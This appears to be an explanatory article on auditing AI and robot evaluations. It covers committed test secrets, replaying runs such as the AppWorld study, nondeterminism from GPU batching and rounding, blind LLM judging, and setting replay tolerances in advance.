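The final test has its own secret, which the validator commits to before training begins and never uses in the weekly checks. After the twelfth week, the developer freezes one controller, and the validator runs it on 10,000 episodes drawn from the secret and a later beacon value. No earlier answer depended on these episodes, so B = 0 and the margin is 1.2 points.

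If the robot fails in 3% of the final episodes, the formula bounds its true failure rate at 4.2%, with 95% confidence. An exact calculation for counts of rare failures lowers this bound to about 3.3%, because Hoeffding's inequality is loose when the rate is far from one half. A robot that misses the required standard can be tested again after more training, but the validator then needs a new secret and a new beacon round, and has to publish both results.

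## Replaying the check after the reveal

Once the final test is over, the validator publishes the secret s, and an auditor replays the check. For the walking robot, this takes five steps.

1. Verify the opening. Recompute the commitment from s and the generator's code, and compare it with the published one.
2. Regenerate the test cases. Compute the test seed from s and the signed beacon value, and expand it into the slope, grip and push of all 10,000 episodes.
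3. Confirm the other files. Check the controller against the hash from the freeze, and the grader against a hash published with the commitment.
4. Rerun the controller on every episode.
5. Compare the outcomes, first episode by episode and then in total.

The first three steps take little compute, so a wrong seed or a swapped file ends the audit before anyone simulates 28 hours of walking.

The grader, the program that turns a run into a score, needs its own hash because a small change to it can change the score a lot. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) scored the same language model answers to 1,319 maths problems using three different rules for finding the final number in each answer. The scores ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.

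### What the validator has to store

| Missing record | What the auditor can no longer do |
|---|---|
| Secret or salt | Confirm that the test used the committed seed |
| Generator code | Recreate the episodes |
| Controller file | Rerun the agent |
| Grader code | Recompute the score from a run |
| Run settings, such as time limits | Give the agent the same conditions |
| Software versions and hardware model | Tell a false report from a changed computer |
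| Actions and outcome of each episode | Find out which episodes differ |
| Log of all attempts, including crashes | Notice that the validator reported the best of several runs |

Settings can affect a score more than the agent does. When Verma raised the maximum answer length from 8 tokens to 1,024, the same model's score on the same problems rose from 0.08% to 93.18%, because the short limit had cut off nearly every answer before it reached a number.

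Replaying a language model's run requires a longer list of records, including the program that splits text into tokens, the exact prompt template, the numerical precision, the state of any cache, and the other requests the server was handling at the time. Verma warns that even a complete list doesn't guarantee an identical run, but it helps an auditor find out why two runs differ.

### The AppWorld replay study

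The simulator, the agent and the libraries they use may each have their own random number generator, and seeding one does not seed the others. Sharing a single generator is also a problem, because one extra draw changes the result of every later draw.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured the effect on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write Python code to operate simulated apps such as a phone and an email account. They took all 71 failed runs from an archive of 147 and reran the recorded code without calling a language model. They replayed each run twice with the declared settings, including the seed 123, and twice more with Python's random number generator reset to 123 before every step, for a total of 284 replays. Under each setup, a run counted as matching only if both replays matched the archive.

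| What had to match | Declared settings | Seed reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the gap in the first row came from logins. AppWorld gives each login token a random expiry time, and the recorded programs often printed the token. All 41 runs with at most one login matched under both policies. Of the 30 runs with more logins, one matched under the declared settings and 27 with resets. The archived runs had presumably reset the generator in a similar way, although Liu and Lu don't claim to know this.

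In four other runs, the printed text and the verdict matched under the declared settings, but the replays left different data in the phone's database. An auditor who compared only the text and the verdict would have missed the difference.

A full match does not rule out a difference between the replays. One run matched under both policies, but its generator had stopped at a different position in each. When Liu and Lu added one more step, an identical request for a password-reset code, both replays printed the same reply but stored different codes. When they set the generator to the same value in both replays just before the request, the codes matched.

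Resetting the seed also made all 20 of that run's logins produce the same token, because each login drew the same expiry time. Under the declared settings, they produced 20 different tokens. As a result, logging out in the replay with resets cancelled a token that still worked in the other replay. A validator can avoid such side effects by giving each source of randomness its own seed.

The order of the auditor's steps also matters. If Liu and Lu had exported the databases after grading instead of before, the number of matches with resets would have fallen from 68 to 58, because the grader left the export program pointing at a different copy of the data. The auditor should compare snapshots taken before grading.

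These counts come from one old version of AppWorld and one agent, so they don't give a general rate. Liu and Lu found no mismatches in 12 cases from another benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

### Rounding errors and shared servers

Two runs can differ even if every random number is the same. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the answer. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the last 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

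Graphics processors split long sums among many small processors, and the split depends on how much other work there is. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four numbers. If a request is alone, two processors share the work and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If three other requests arrive with it, one processor adds all four numbers in order.

Language-model servers process requests from many users together in batches of varying size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab showed in September 2025 that this variation is the main reason a model gives different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero, the setting at which it always picks the highest-scoring token.

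When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in score can change the output. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) traces one case in which a token's score at step 280 changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which put a different token first and made the rest of the text diverge. This happened with only one request in the batch, because a default software component was not repeatable. With ordinary batching, two runs of the same request alongside different other requests produced the same text in only 52.59% of comparisons.

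A physics simulator on a graphics processor can have the same problem. If a simulated robot is close to tipping over, a difference in the last digit may determine whether it falls.

### Changed software and hosted models

New software can change the order of the sums too. A language model combines information from earlier tokens in a step called attention. When Verma swapped the program that computes this step for another that does the same mathematics, the text of 39% to 55% of answers changed, depending on the model. When Verma repeated runs of one of the models with the same program, they differed in fewer than 1% of cases.

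Hardware matters in the same way. In *Stateful Worlds, Stateless Elasticity* (2026), a paper about models that generate interactive worlds, separate graphics processors of the same design produced bit-for-bit identical output, but output from different designs differed from the first block. A silent downgrade of one library also broke the match, and only a byte-by-byte comparison revealed it.

If the auditor can reach a model only through a company's interface, the auditor has no file to hash, and the company may update or withdraw the model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes tests of the open model GLM-4.6 by the research group Epoch AI. The model scored around 80% on a set of science questions through some providers and below 40% through others. Some providers cut answers short or passed on the wrong settings. *Pollard* (2026), which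 describes a system for controlling and replaying agents, treats a rerun of a hosted model as a new random experiment, not a replay.

Live websites also change. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) list eight earlier benchmarks for web agents, five of which are not deterministic. For their own benchmark, they built ten imitation websites, which they host themselves, and they log every change of state.

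### What repeatable inference costs

One solution is to use batch-invariant kernels, programs that make the processor add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. Zhao and colleagues report that these kernels more than double the response time and cut the amount of text a server can produce by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when a single request needs a repeatable answer, output drops by 56% for the whole batch.

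Keeping the batch shape constant and the kernels unchanged slows the system less than switching to batch-invariant kernels. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt by itself, then pad the batch to a constant size while the model writes its answers. Their system produced 15% to 324% more text than batch-invariant kernels did. Qi and colleagues keep the prompts together but pad them to a fixed width. On vLLM, a widely used server program, this increased response time by 5.4% to 6.9%.

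Both methods require the auditor to use the same hardware, software and batch settings as the validator. That's a serious restriction for a public service, but an auditor can usually copy the settings if the validator recorded them.

A setting meant to make outputs repeatable may not work for every model. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared outputs bit for bit. In vLLM's batch-invariant mode, Llama 3.1 8B passed every test, but Gemma 3 4B, run with the same attention software, matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons when the batch changed. Their server program, Vosti, has a machine-checked proof and matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it is slower than vLLM's ordinary mode. A validator should therefore test repeatability on the exact model it plans to check.

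Whole-number arithmetic avoids rounding in sums. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes a system whose output is bit-for-bit identical as long as the batching stays the same. It is no faster than ordinary inference, and its results match the original model's only within a stated tolerance. A developer using it should convert the agent before the freeze, so the validator tests the converted version.

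### Three levels of replay

An auditor who can't repeat a run exactly can still check part of it.

| Level | What the auditor does | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Regrade | Feeds the stored actions to the simulator and grader | The published score follows from these actions |
| Rerun | Runs the frozen agent on the same episodes | This agent gets this score on the committed test |
| Repeat | Runs the frozen agent on fresh seeds | The agent performs about this well in general |

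Regrading is the level that takes the least compute, and it doesn't need the agent, so it works for models that can only be reached through an interface. The AppWorld replays used regrading. But regrading cannot show where the actions came from. A dishonest validator could record a good robot's movements and attribute them to a bad one, and only rerunning the agent would expose this.

Rerunning a check with the same seeds also reproduces any lucky results. In *MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents in the game Minecraft learn from experience, one small gain depended on a single seed out of five. Rerunning those five seeds would have produced the same gain, but new seeds could have shown whether it was real.

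Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give an example of the third level in *A Jagged Frontier*. They tested whether coding agents still fix bugs after someone rewrites the surrounding code without changing what it does, for instance by renaming variables or swapping the branches of an if statement. For each of 54 tasks, the agent worked 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 random rewrites. The published sampling procedure takes no random seed, and the result is a distribution of success rates instead of one run to reproduce.

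Repeated runs are essential because an agent that solves a task half the time will get different outcomes in half of all pairs of runs. A success on the original code and a failure on one rewrite would therefore mean little. Across 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark, the average success rate fell by up to 6.7 percentage points, and six of the falls were statistically significant. Another team would draw other rewrites and get slightly different numbers, which is appropriate because the claim is about rewritten code in general rather than 20 particular versions.

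Rerunning the check with fresh seeds is a poor way to catch a false report, though. If the robot fails in 3% of episodes, the failure rates in two sets of 10,000 episodes typically differ by about 0.24 percentage points by chance. A validator who understated the failure rate by 0.2 points would probably go undetected, whereas an exact rerun would expose even one altered episode.

### Committing to a judge's verdict

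Language models often grade essays or conversations, and the same model may give the same answer a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next. The auditor therefore can't verify a score by recomputing it, but can check that it existed before the judge or its operator had a reason to change it.

1. The operator removes the names of the competing models and shows the judge their answers.
2. The judge gives a score, and the operator publishes its salted hash.
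3. The operator reveals which model wrote each answer.
4. The operator publishes the score and the salt, and anyone can compare them with the hash.

*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* proposes a scheme of this kind and reports a pilot on whether names affect scores. Seven language models scored three models' answers to 58 questions, once without the name of the model that wrote the answer and once with it. Some judges seemed to favour particular models. For example, Llama 3.3 70B scored GPT-OSS 120B's answers to political questions 1.56 points higher when the name was shown (p = 0.0033).

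That result rests on only nine questions and is one of many comparisons. Grouping the questions into factual and subjective ones gives 36 combinations of judge, author and category. Three have p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about two. None is below about 0.0014, the threshold under the simplest correction for 36 comparisons. The pilot is a reason to run a larger study, but it is weak evidence that naming the author changes the scores.

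Blind judging is still a sensible precaution, but the commitment only proves when the operator fixed the score. A judge may recognise a model by its style. The operator may also privately tell the judge the models' names, or run it ten times and commit to the score the operator prefers. Such manipulation would be harder if the operator published a hash of the answers and the judge's prompt beforehand, and another organisation logged every call to the judge. The auditor can later send the stored answers to the same judge several times to check whether the committed score is typical.

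### Setting a tolerance in advance

A tolerance is how far a replay may differ from the original before the auditor counts it as a failure. Anyone who chooses it after seeing a mismatch can excuse almost any difference, so the validator should publish it with the commitment. Verma distinguishes three standards: identical output, task results within a set limit, and averages within a set interval. If the robot's simulator repeats exactly, the tolerance should be zero, and one changed episode is a failure.

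Otherwise the validator has to measure the normal variation first. Suppose it runs an earlier controller twice on the same episodes and finds that 1% of the outcomes change. Over 10,000 episodes, an honest replay should then change about 100 outcomes, with a standard deviation of about 10. Since changes in either direction are equally likely, the total number of failures should also differ by about 10. With a margin of three standard deviations, the validator could reject a replay if more than 130 outcomes change or if the totals differ by more than 30.

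Counting changed outcomes is a stronger test than comparing total failures. If the validator secretly tested a different controller that also fails in 5% of episodes, but in unrelated ones, the totals would probably agree to within about 30 failures. But the two controllers would have different outcomes in about 950 episodes, far more than the 130 allowed.

Outcomes should also be compared one by one when replaying language models. Verma switched on prefix caching, which saves time by reusing earlier work when prompts begin with the same text. The wording changed in 34% to 47% of the answers, so requiring identical text would reject many honest replays. Average accuracy moved by less than one percentage point, even though 1.1% to 2.0% of the answers went from right to wrong, so checking only the average would miss changes that cancel out.

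Any check that tolerates normal variation can miss faults of the same size. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, tested a set of checks by planting known faults in a calculation that language models use. The tolerance was the gap between two neighbouring numbers that the computer can represent, which was the smallest tolerance that still allowed legitimate rounding differences. Four of the five kinds of rounding fault escaped every check because they never moved a result by more than that gap.

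A tighter tolerance would have rejected correct programs, so Chen instead removed the legitimate differences between them, which lets the auditor require an exact match. Restricting certain scaling factors in the model to powers of two made two different programs produce identical text for all eight test prompts at each of three model sizes. The restriction changed the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, by between −0.28% and +0.48%.

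The rules also have to cover replays that never finish. Liu and Lu gave their one unfinished AppWorld run four more attempts of ten minutes each, and it still didn't finish. They recorded its result as unknown, not as a match or a mismatch. An auditor can do the same, but the validator should also announce how many unknown results count as a failed audit. Without that limit, a dishonest validator could avoid failing by making the check too slow to replay.
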